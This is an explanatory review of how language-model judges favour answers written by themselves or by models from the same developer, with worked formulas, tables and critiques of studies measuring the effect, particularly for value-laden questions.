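# Self-Preference and Family Preference in Language-Model Judges of Value-Laden Responses

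## Judge models, model families and value-laden responses

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. The evaluator gives the judge a question, one or more answers and instructions about what counts as good, and the judge returns a verdict, usually with a few sentences of explanation. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use the verdicts to rank models, to select the preferred answers on which they train later models, and to decide how to develop a model further. Benchmark builders need judges because many of the requests people make of a chatbot, such as one for an engaging travel post about Hawaii, have no set answer that a program could check, as it can with a multiple-choice question.

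People can check a judge model's verdicts, but this is slow and costs money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues set out to make the first systematic study of judge models. They paid 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions and collected about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, their strongest judge, agreed with the labellers on 85% of the first-round comparisons in which neither side called a tie, while two labellers agreed with each other on 81%. Evaluators have since used judges in medicine, law and child safety, where a wrong verdict does more harm. Giving the same verdict every time does not make a judge good. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

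### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her siblings that their father is ill, though he has asked her to keep it secret. Answer A sets out both sides, with caveats, and leaves the choice to her. Answer B tells her to keep her promise.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers at once and picks the better one. A short prompt could be, "Here are a question and two answers, A and B. Which answer is better? Reply A, B or tie." This format handles small differences well, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. For n models, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs per question, or 15 pairs for six models and 190 for twenty.

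In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and rates it, for example from 1 to 10, which takes one call per answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the evaluator changes judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, add that without a reference answer, a judge's score changes easily with the context.

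Rubric grading splits the verdict into separate criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or not, such as "Does the answer acknowledge the father's wish for secrecy? Reply yes or no." The evaluator adds up the points and can subtract some for faults such as wordiness. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that this format removes the rival answer and the numerical scale, and the errors each introduces. HealthBench uses the format to grade responses to 5,000 medical conversations, with 48,562 separate criteria.

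Evaluators also use rubrics in which the judge picks a score level from a list, and the order of the list affects the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges and found that reordering the levels alone changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

It is unclear which grading format best tracks expert opinion. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that attorneys recovered the order of the answers' levels almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely at all when they scored against a rubric. A GPT-5.4 grader also agreed more closely with the attorneys when it compared pairs. But a pairwise verdict alone is hard to reconcile with a grader's duty to give reasons, for example to a law student who fails an exam.

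### Questions with a key and questions without one

When a question has a known correct answer, it is possible to prove that a judge is wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers, $115 and $295, to a question about the total price of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. GPT-4 correctly calculated subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but it added them up to $295 and chose the second answer. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 itself gave when asked for the total alone. On a set of math problems, when they had the judge solve each problem first and then showed it that solution beside the two answers, its failures fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

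Nobody can do the same for the woman with the secret. Her father has some right to decide who knows about his health, and she promised to keep his secret. Her siblings also have a stake, because they may want time with him or the illness may run in the family. Answer B puts the promise first, and a different answer could put the siblings first. Answer A doesn't choose, which itself reflects a view about how far a chatbot should steer her. A response is value-laden when it has to rank competing values like this, so that there is no agreed key for which answer is right.

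An open-ended question is not necessarily value-laden. The travel post about Hawaii has no answer key either, but disagreement about it is mostly a matter of taste. A value-laden question can also have checkable parts. Whether the father's illness is hereditary is a medical fact, and an answer that gets it wrong is a worse answer. But no fact settles how much his wish should weigh against his children's interest in knowing.

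A rubric does not remove the problem, because whoever writes the criteria decides part of the ranking before the judge applies them. Answer A earns the point if the criterion is "presents both sides", but Answer B earns it if the criterion is "gives a clear recommendation". *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compares judges on exam questions using official point values for each part of an answer, but questions about family secrets have no official marking scheme.

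Favouritism can only be detected by comparing a judge's scores with an estimate of what the answers deserved. This estimate, the reference judgment, can come from a program, from people or from a panel of other models. A program is enough for the example of Benjamin's books, but for the example of the secret an evaluator has to ask people or models, who may disagree for good reasons. *SoK* describes such a disagreement in a Thai bar exam, where the grading regulation did not cover one point and three examiners did not all read it the same way. Of 26 judge models, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. An evaluator who treated the majority as the truth would have counted those 22 as accurate.

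Much of the evidence on favouritism comes from less value-laden material. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) deliberately excluded overly subjective requests from their 596 prompts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study emphasises helpfulness and largely neglects safety. The results of both studies should therefore be applied with some care to the case of the father's secret.

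### Who wrote the answer

The respondent is the model whose answer the judge is grading. A model family is the line of models from one developer, such as the Claude, GPT or Qwen models. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Answer A and GPT-5 wrote Answer B. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the judge and rates Answer A higher than its quality warrants, that is self-preference. If Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge and does the same, that is family preference, because another Claude model wrote the answer. A Qwen judge can show neither bias here, since neither answer came from a Qwen model. Both definitions refer to quality because a strong model that ranks its own answer first may be right.

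Which models count as a family is partly a convention. Pombal and colleagues group Gemma 3 27B with Gemma 3 12B, for example, and GPT-5 with the open-weight GPT-oss-120B. They also note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data or use one model's outputs to train another (distillation). They consider how to measure this relatedness an open question.

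Authors use the labels loosely, so a study's terms may not show what it measured. Zheng and colleagues wrote of "self-enhancement bias", which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats as another name for self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate self-bias and family-bias separately. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose judges are also among the models being graded, uses "self-preference bias" for leniency towards a judge's whole family, and found no strong pattern of it. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge graded its own text, so any favouritism they found is family preference only. A study that pools a judge's own answers with those of other models in its family cannot separate the two preferences.

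### Position and length

Position bias, a judge's habit of preferring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, can also be mistaken for favouritism. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, so that the two answers were similar, and then showed each pair to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases.

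That was a hard test with early models, but later judges show the same fault. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, with judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the order changed, and 78.8% did with the Gemma judge. If a judge were merely undecided, and an answer won with the same probability p in each order, independently, the two verdicts would name different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A rate above 50% therefore means that the order itself is affecting the verdicts.

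If an evaluator always puts the judge's own answer first, a judge that strongly favours the first position will appear to prefer its own work even if it doesn't. The usual precaution is to run each pair in both orders and record a win only when the verdicts match, counting a mismatch as a tie. This cancels the position effect but, as Awuni and colleagues observe, also hides any real self-preference in the mismatched pairs. This problem is probably worse for value-laden questions. Zheng and colleagues found that verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped in 86% of math and coding comparisons, but in only 36% of humanities comparisons.

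The second fault is length bias, or verbosity bias, in which a judge prefers the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

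A judge that prefers long answers can appear to favour its own answers when they run long. If Answer A came from the judge and is three times as long as Answer B, a preference for length and a preference for its own answers predict the same verdict. Conversely, Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a judge that writes short answers but prefers long ones could inflate its own scores and still appear neutral. In their data on nine judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, controlling for length hardly changed the estimates of self-preference and family preference. However, they were comparing the judges' scores with human scores, and that comparison had already accounted for most of the link between length and high ratings.

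### What the MT-Bench paper found

Zheng and colleagues (2023) were the first to name the possibility that judges favour answers they generated themselves. They called it "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. They tested for it with MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to math. Six models answered the questions, and three of them (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) also served as judges. The researchers then compared each model's win rate under each judge with its win rate under human labellers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher under its own judging than under human judging, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

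Zheng and colleagues did not call this proof. The judges also raised the win rates of some other models, the data were limited and the differences were small, so they wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. A judge can also disagree with human labellers for reasons unrelated to authorship, such as a preference for longer answers. A clean experiment would show a judge the same answer in its own style and in another model's, with quality held constant. Zheng and colleagues thought this hard to do because rewriting an answer in a different style tends to change its quality. The effects of length and position are easier to study because a researcher can pad an answer or move it to second place and check whether the verdict changes.

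One way around the obstacle is to keep the answer fixed and vary the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. This held even for models whose answers rarely came first, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for position and for how generously each judge scored overall.

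## Self-preference: a judge's extra credit for its own answers

A judge's high marks for its own answers can mix deserved credit with self-preference, and a small example shows how to separate the two. Suppose Judge A scores a batch of answers from 1 to 10. It gives its own answers 8.0 on average and other models' answers 7.0, a gap of 1.0 in its own favour. Several outside judges then score the same batch. They give A's answers 7.8 and the other answers 7.0, so they also think A's answers are better, by 0.8. The extra credit is the difference between the two gaps:

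(8.0 − 7.0) − (7.8 − 7.0) = 0.2

The raw gap overstates A's self-preference by a factor of five.

The calculation needs all four numbers because some judges score everything generously. If A adds half a point to every score, its averages become 8.5 and 7.5. Comparing only the two scores for A's answers, 8.5 from A and 7.8 from the outsiders, gives 0.7, most of which comes from A's generosity. The full calculation still gives 0.2, because the extra half point raises both of A's averages and cancels out. The result can also be negative. If A had given its own answers 7.5 and the others 7.0, it would still have scored its own higher, but the excess would be 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, meaning that A favored its own answers less than the outsiders did.

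Even four numbers can be misleading, because judges differ in how widely they spread their marks. Suppose A stretches every gap of 0.8 on the outsiders' scale into a gap of 1.0 on its own. Then A gives 8.0 to any answer that the outsiders rate 7.8, whoever wrote it. To test for self-preference, an evaluator has to look at A's marks for other models' answers that the outsiders also rate 7.8. A is favouring itself if it gives those answers 7.8, but not if it gives them 8.0 as well.

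### Subtracting gold judgments

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction for pairwise comparison, which produces win rates instead of average scores. The correction is called the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.

They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into chances of winning. Let d be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let b be the extra credit that the judge gives itself. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(d + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A judge with no bias would pick that answer with probability σ(d). The DBG score is the average, over all questions, of

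σ(d + b) − σ(d)

The self-preference score is the win rate of the judge's answers under its own judging minus their win rate under the gold judgments. A positive score means the judge favors its own answers more than the gold judgments do.

Nobody can observe true quality, so the researchers used the votes of a panel of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the gold judgments. The main judges under test were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, so no panel member voted on its own family. Each judge compared its answers with a rival's on 500 items from each of three sets: general requests (AlpacaEval), questions that test truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and German sentences to translate into English. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, averaged the judge's probabilities and took the answer with the higher average as the winner.

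Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged the same pairs of their answers to the general requests. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so relative to the panel, Qwen marked itself down by 2.2 points and Llama marked itself up by 4.5. Without the panel's figure, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly.

Other scores on the same set varied widely. The raw version of Llama-3.1-8B, not yet trained to follow instructions, credited itself with 21.6 points too many, against 0.4 for the 70B version. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) Among Qwen 2.5 judges facing Llama-3.1-70B, the 0.5B model scored 41.7, the 14B model 2.1 and the 32B model 2.6. Two models built on the 32B Qwen that reason at length before they answer, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 0.6 and 4.8, so training a model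 to reason did not reliably make it fairer. The researchers concluded that larger judges favour themselves less and recommended using them.

Comparing DBG scores between judges is risky, though, because the same extra credit produces different scores against stronger and weaker rivals. If b = 0.4, a judge facing a rival of equal quality picks its own answer 59.9% of the time instead of 50%, a DBG score of 9.9. Against a much weaker rival, with d = 3, it picks its own answer 96.8% of the time instead of 95.3%, a score of 1.5. QwQ-32B's low score may partly reflect this, because the panel already picked its answers in 92.4% of comparisons, which left little room for QwQ-32B to pick them more often.

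Position bias can also make self-preference harder to measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku separately because they could not see its probabilities. It changed its verdict on over 45% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. On the remaining pairs it chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, against 88.0% for the panel. They wrote only that the model may favour itself, and that caution seems right because the 96.6% figure leaves out nearly half the data.

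### A regression on human ratings

Spiliopoulou and colleagues worked with direct scores and used people as the reference. Their nine judges first answered the 596 prompts themselves and then scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source text. Three trained annotators rated every answer with the same rubrics, and the mean of their ratings became the reference score S. The researchers then fitted one equation to all the judges' scores:

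score = α + δ + β·S + γ·own + λ·family + η + error

"Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" equals 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it; otherwise each is 0. Each judge has its own δ for its general generosity and its own β for how strongly its scores rise with the human ones. These account for Judge A's generosity and its stretched scale. The term η adjusts for differences between the six qualities, and α is a common baseline.

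The coefficient γ measures self-preference, the extra marks a judge gives its own answers over unrelated models' answers that people rated equally good. In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5, the judge gives the unrelated model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.65. The coefficient λ measures family preference in the same way. Because "family" is 0 for the judge's own answers, a judge that favours only itself does not get a higher λ.

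In judgments from November 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favoured their own answers, while Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did. Llama 3 8B had a clearly negative coefficient, meaning it marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also gave higher scores to other models in their family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference.

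The effects are small in absolute terms. The researchers put the observed self-preference at about 0.02, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also about 0.02 apart, so self-preference could determine which of the two ranked higher.

Averaging over six qualities hides differences between them. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers most on logical correctness, and Mistral Large did so on faithfulness. Llama 3 8B's bias against its own answers came largely from faithfulness, where people saw very little difference between the models. Most judges also favoured their own answers more on open-ended questions than on summaries. The task itself might explain this, but the summarisation sets are older, and the researchers suspect that some judges had seen this material in training and learned to prefer human or teacher-model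 summaries. They could not check this without the training data.

The main results held up under a different form of the equation and when scores from model judges replaced the human ratings. Dropping the weakest models shrank the estimates slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed significant. HELM Instruct, a second dataset with crowdworkers' ratings, gave positive self-preference estimates for two earlier models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

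The weak point is the human score. If GPT-4o's answers are better in some way that the annotators miss, and GPT-4o as a judge notices it, the equation will include that deserved credit in γ. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and their annotators disagreed a fair amount. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, averaged 0.28. It was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness, and 0.15 for conciseness and faithfulness. They respond that alpha is unreliable when nearly all ratings are high, and that all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. This is a fair defence of the annotators but a weaker one of the reference score, because ratings that are nearly all high give little information about which answer is better.

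### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Questions with an answer key avoid this problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 math problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+), where a program can check every answer. Eleven judges from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 lines compared their own answers with those of the same seven respondents, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw both orders and could declare a tie.

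For the test, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They then took the cases where the judge's answer was the wrong one and counted how often the judge preferred it anyway:

harmful self-preference = (cases where the judge picks its own wrong answer) ÷ (cases where its answer is wrong and the rival's is right)

They calculated this share against each rival and averaged the seven results. A perfect judge would score 0%.

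When strong judges preferred their own answers, the preference was usually justified. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55.2% of its math comparisons. In the subset of those cases where only one of the two answers was right, its own was the right one 97.3% of the time. Models that did better on a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 for math, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code.

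A strong judge's self-preference is a problem on questions it gets wrong. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 86.2% of the time in math, 73.5% on factual questions and 62.7% in code. The much weaker Llama-3.2-3B did so 32.7%, 30.1% and 44.4% of the time. On math and factual questions, better models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to stick with the ones they made.

The 86.2% needs some caution because it is an average of seven figures. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% against five rivals but only about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A model that makes few mistakes also leaves few cases to count, and a later rerun of the experiment found only 20 usable wrong answers for this judge on the math set.

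### Uncertainty that looks like favouritism

The rerun comes from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), in which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue that earlier studies of self-preference, including the wrong-answer test, lack a control group. A judge that cannot solve a problem is probably also bad at grading solutions to it. It may guess, or it may accept the same mistake in any answer. Either way, it will often vote for its own wrong answer for reasons that may have nothing to do with who wrote it.

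Guessing alone can produce an enormous apparent bias. Let w be the share of comparisons that the judge deserves to win, u the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and m the same probability when its answer is better. The difference between its self-awarded win rate and its deserved one is then

(1 − w)·u − w·(1 − m)

The first part is credit the judge gave itself without earning it, and the second is credit it earned but did not give itself. For a judge that chooses at random, u and m are both 0.5, and the expression becomes 0.5 − w. If such a judge deserves to win 8% of the time, it appears to favour itself by 42 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a DBG score of 41.7, looks very similar to this judge. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same AlpacaEval data and found that the model voted for itself with an average probability of 49.8% on the comparisons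 it should have lost.

Their control is to take the judge's answer out. They start with a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, according to the answer key or a panel. They look for another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that rival. Then they show the judge this stand-in answer beside the rival's and record how likely the judge is to vote for it. If several stand-ins are available, they average over them. The measure of self-preference is

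P(votes for its own losing answer) − P(votes for another model's losing answer)

The question is equally hard in both comparisons, but in the second the judge has no answer of its own to favour. The researchers applied this method to four earlier experiments, including those of Chen, Wang and colleagues and Chen, Wei and colleagues, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons in all. The table gives eight of their results, in percentage points. The researchers report the first and last numbers in each row, and the middle number is the difference between them.

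| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for stand-in's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General requests | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General requests | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 37.6 | 28.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
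| Llama-3.2-3B | Factual questions | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

After the control, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The rest of the paper makes clear that the judge's uncertainty explains the other 89.6%, though the abstract can be read as if that were the part that survived. The 89.6% matches a plain average of the reductions over 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. That average gives Qwen2.5-72B's 20 math problems as much weight as another judge's 2,000 general requests, and judges that mark themselves down pull the total towards zero. It is therefore a poor guide to any single judge. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 9B, for example, each kept more than half of their measured self-preference on general requests.

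The control also varied by task, removing about 99% of the effect on math problems but 83% on translation, 79% on general requests and 68% on truthfulness. More of the effect seems to remain when answers are open-ended, which matters for value-laden responses, although the news summaries do not fit this pattern.

The control also reverses the relationship between model size and self-preference that the DBG scores had suggested. On general requests, the self-preference that remained in the Qwen 2.5 judges was close to zero or slightly negative for the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, then 4.9 points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B. The small models had looked biased because they were guessing. The DBG scores of the larger models were low partly because the score is a net figure, in which credit that a judge wrongly withholds from its good answers offsets credit that it wrongly gives to its bad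 ones. An evaluator who picked a large judge for its low DBG score might therefore get one that favours its own answers more.

This test also calls for caution, partly because the stand-ins may not match the judge's answers in quality. Two answers can lose to the same rival by very different margins. For the news summaries, GPT-4's stand-ins came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models, which quite possibly lost narrowly where GPT-4 lost badly. If so, GPT-4's negative result is partly a correct judgment of quality. Roytburg and colleagues checked for such mismatches and found that the overall win rates of judges and their stand-ins correlated at 0.85. On the tasks with answer keys, they got broadly similar results when they used only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only the two models closest to it in accuracy. Leaving out stand-ins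 from the judge's own family also changed little.

The other reason concerns what an evaluator wants to know. Suppose a judge gets 12 as the answer to a problem when the correct answer is 15. It will prefer any solution that ends in 12, including its own. The control counts this as uncertainty and subtracts it, which is right if the question is whether a judge rewards its own authorship. But a developer who uses the judge to rank models still gets a ranking in which answers that share the judge's mistakes win too often. For that developer, the 86.2% is closer to the relevant number, even though it comes from a small sample.

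### What stands in for true quality

All of these methods need a reference judgment, even the stand-in test, because somebody has to decide which answers lost before its control can start. If every judge in a study scores every model, the other judges can serve as the reference, as they did for Judge A.

The choice of reference can change the result. In a later part of their study, Chen, Wang and colleagues removed DeepSeek-V3 from the three-member panel because they were using it to rewrite answers. Before any rewriting, this change raised Llama-3.1-70B's DBG score against the 8B version from 0.4 to 3.3 and lowered the 8B version's score from 21.6 to 18.7. The two changes are equal and opposite, which is what happens when the judges' verdicts stay the same and the panel's opinion of the pair changes. For the 70B model, removing one panel member made the difference between almost no self-preference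 and a noticeable amount.

They also compared the full panel with human annotators on 100 requests answered by two Llama models. The larger model's win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the annotators. The panel and the annotators agreed on 74% of individual requests, but two voters choosing at random at those rates would agree on about 54%. The panel is therefore better at estimating a win rate over many requests than at judging which of two answers is better.

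Using a reference model related to the judge can bias the measurement of self-preference. For news summaries, Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which answers had lost, and the judges under test were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same developer. If GPT-5 has any family preference, it will have failed to mark some of the weaker GPT summaries as losers, and those it did mark will be unusually bad. The judges would then seem to favor their own summaries less than they do. Human annotators or an answer key would avoid this problem, but value-laden questions have no answer key, and annotators who weigh a father's wish for secrecy differently will produce different estimates of the same judge's self-preference.

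## Family preference: extra credit for answers from the same developer's models

Barring models from grading their own answers prevents self-preference but not family preference. A judge such as Claude Haiku 4.5 can still overrate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer.

Self-preference and family preference do not always occur together. In the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Claude and GPT judges raised the scores of other models from their own developers, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Measuring family preference alone requires excluding each judge's own answers, comparing its developer's other models with models from other developers, and accounting for the possibility that the former wrote better answers.

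### A panel without self-grading

Awuni and colleagues ran such an experiment on four open-weight families (families whose developers publish the model files): Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They used 194 prompts, 78 from MT-Bench, 68 from AlpacaEval 2.0 and 48 from WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users. Four families give six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. The researchers excluded a fifth family, Falcon, from the main result under criteria they had set before calculating any preference scores, and included it only in a sensitivity check. The Falcon judge declared a tie in 88.5% of trials, and the judges rarely preferred Falcon's answers.

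The researchers scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged the scores from the two orders. They then averaged over all prompts and opponents to get each judge's support for each family, a number between 0 and 1. There are 16 such numbers, one for each combination of judge and family. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so a judge's four numbers always add up to 2.00, and a judge that gives one family more support must give less to another.

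### Why a strong family makes its judge look biased

A natural way to look for favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other three families an average of (2.00 − 0.620) ÷ 3 = 0.460, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.497 and the others 0.501. By this measure, the Qwen judge is heavily biased and the Yi judge is neutral.

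But the other three judges also liked the Qwen answers, giving them 0.544 on average, and they gave the Yi answers only 0.421. The Qwen judge was partly rewarding good work, and the Yi judge was rating weak answers as average. Awuni and colleagues separate the two influences by writing the support that judge j gives family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the strength of family c as judged by the whole panel, and γ_jc is the additional support that judge j gives that family. Both are deviations from an average, so the four values of b sum to zero, as do the values of γ for each judge and for each family.

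For a judge from family f, the strengths of the other three families therefore add up to −b_f, and the judge's extra support for them adds up to −γ_ff. The comparison across families is then

(b_f + γ_ff) − (−b_f − γ_ff) ÷ 3 = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

The strength of the family is still in the result. The alternative is to hold the answers fixed and change the judge, comparing the support that family f gets from its own judge with the average support it gets from the other three:

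(b_f + γ_ff) − (b_f − γ_ff ÷ 3) = (4/3)γ_ff

Now b_f appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the lift, which is the extra support a family gets when its own judge does the grading. The table gives both measures in percentage points. The researchers report the lifts and the Qwen and Yi gaps. The other two gaps can be calculated because each judge's numbers add up to 2.00.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift | Gap between own and other families under its own judge |
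|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | about 6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges looked very different but have the same lift. Across the four families, the gap in the last column correlates at 0.95 with Bradley-Terry ability, so it almost entirely measures which family writes better answers. The lift correlates with ability at −0.24, which means little with four data points. The average lift is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Llama's lift is the least certain, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0, and it fits the earlier regression, in which the Llama judges showed no family preference.

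Awuni and colleagues present three further calculations that lead to the same correction, but these add little. One yields 2.5, 5.7, 6.3 and 5.7 points for Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, which is three quarters of each lift, as the factor of 4/3 requires. The agreement confirms the algebra but is not independent evidence of favouritism.

### What else could produce the lifts

The lift shows that a family's own judge rates its answers higher than outsiders do, but not that the outsiders are right. To check this, the researchers asked three graduate-level annotators to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They excluded one annotator for unreliable work, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. The researchers could match 248 of these to verdicts from all four judges. In those pairs, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of support by about 1.45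 (a coefficient of 0.370). Adding the human verdict to the statistical model barely changed the coefficient, which rose to 0.382.

This check is weaker than it appears because the design almost guarantees the outcome. Suppose people preferred the Qwen answer in a pair with one Qwen answer and one Yi answer. Their verdict is the same whichever model is judging, so it counts in favour of the Qwen judge's relative and equally against the Yi judge's relative, and cancels out over the panel. Adding people's verdicts could therefore hardly change the family coefficient, whether or not the extra support was deserved. A more informative test would take the pairs on which the Qwen judge and the outsiders disagreed and check which answer people preferred. If people usually agreed with the Qwen judge, part of its extra support for Qwen answers would be good judgment.

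Another possible explanation is that some judges are more consistent than others. A judge whose choice changes with the order of the answers gets a score of 0.5 for that pair, so inconsistency pulls its scores for every family towards the middle. Even without favouritism, a consistent judge will therefore support a strong family more than inconsistent judges do. This could explain part of Qwen's lift, because the Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four and its family was the strongest. It cannot explain Gemma's lift, because the Gemma judge was the least consistent and outside judges rated Gemma answers below average. Inconsistency alone would have put the Gemma judge's support for its own family near 0.50 or a little below, but the actual figure was 0.543.

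The size of the effect depends heavily on the prompts and the method. The average lift was 7.7 points on the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval prompts but 3.9 on the WildBench prompts, which are closest to everyday use. Without the Qwen judge, the average fell to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge left it between 7.1 and 9.1. All 72 tested combinations of tie rules, prompt sources and judge sizes gave a positive result, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points with a median of 10.5. The direction looks solid, at least for these models and for English open-ended requests, but the size varies too much for an evaluator to correct a leaderboard by subtracting 6.7 points.

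A rerun with the smaller model of each family as judge, on 66 of the original 200 prompts, gave an average of 6.6 points, though the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero. Awuni and colleagues state that no judge scored its own output. But the rerun used the same answers as the main run, which had the larger models as judges, and the panel has only two models per family. Unless models outside the panel wrote the answers, some judges scored their own text in at least one of the two runs. If the smaller models wrote them, the main result is family preference, as the researchers say, but the rerun measures self-preference.

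### What a change of panel does to the winners

A lift of a few points matters when two models are close. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel drawn equally from all four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two respondents. The verdict, either a winner or a tie, changed in 18.5% of comparisons. They note that their 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the median gap was 1.09 points, although the lift and the gaps measure different things.

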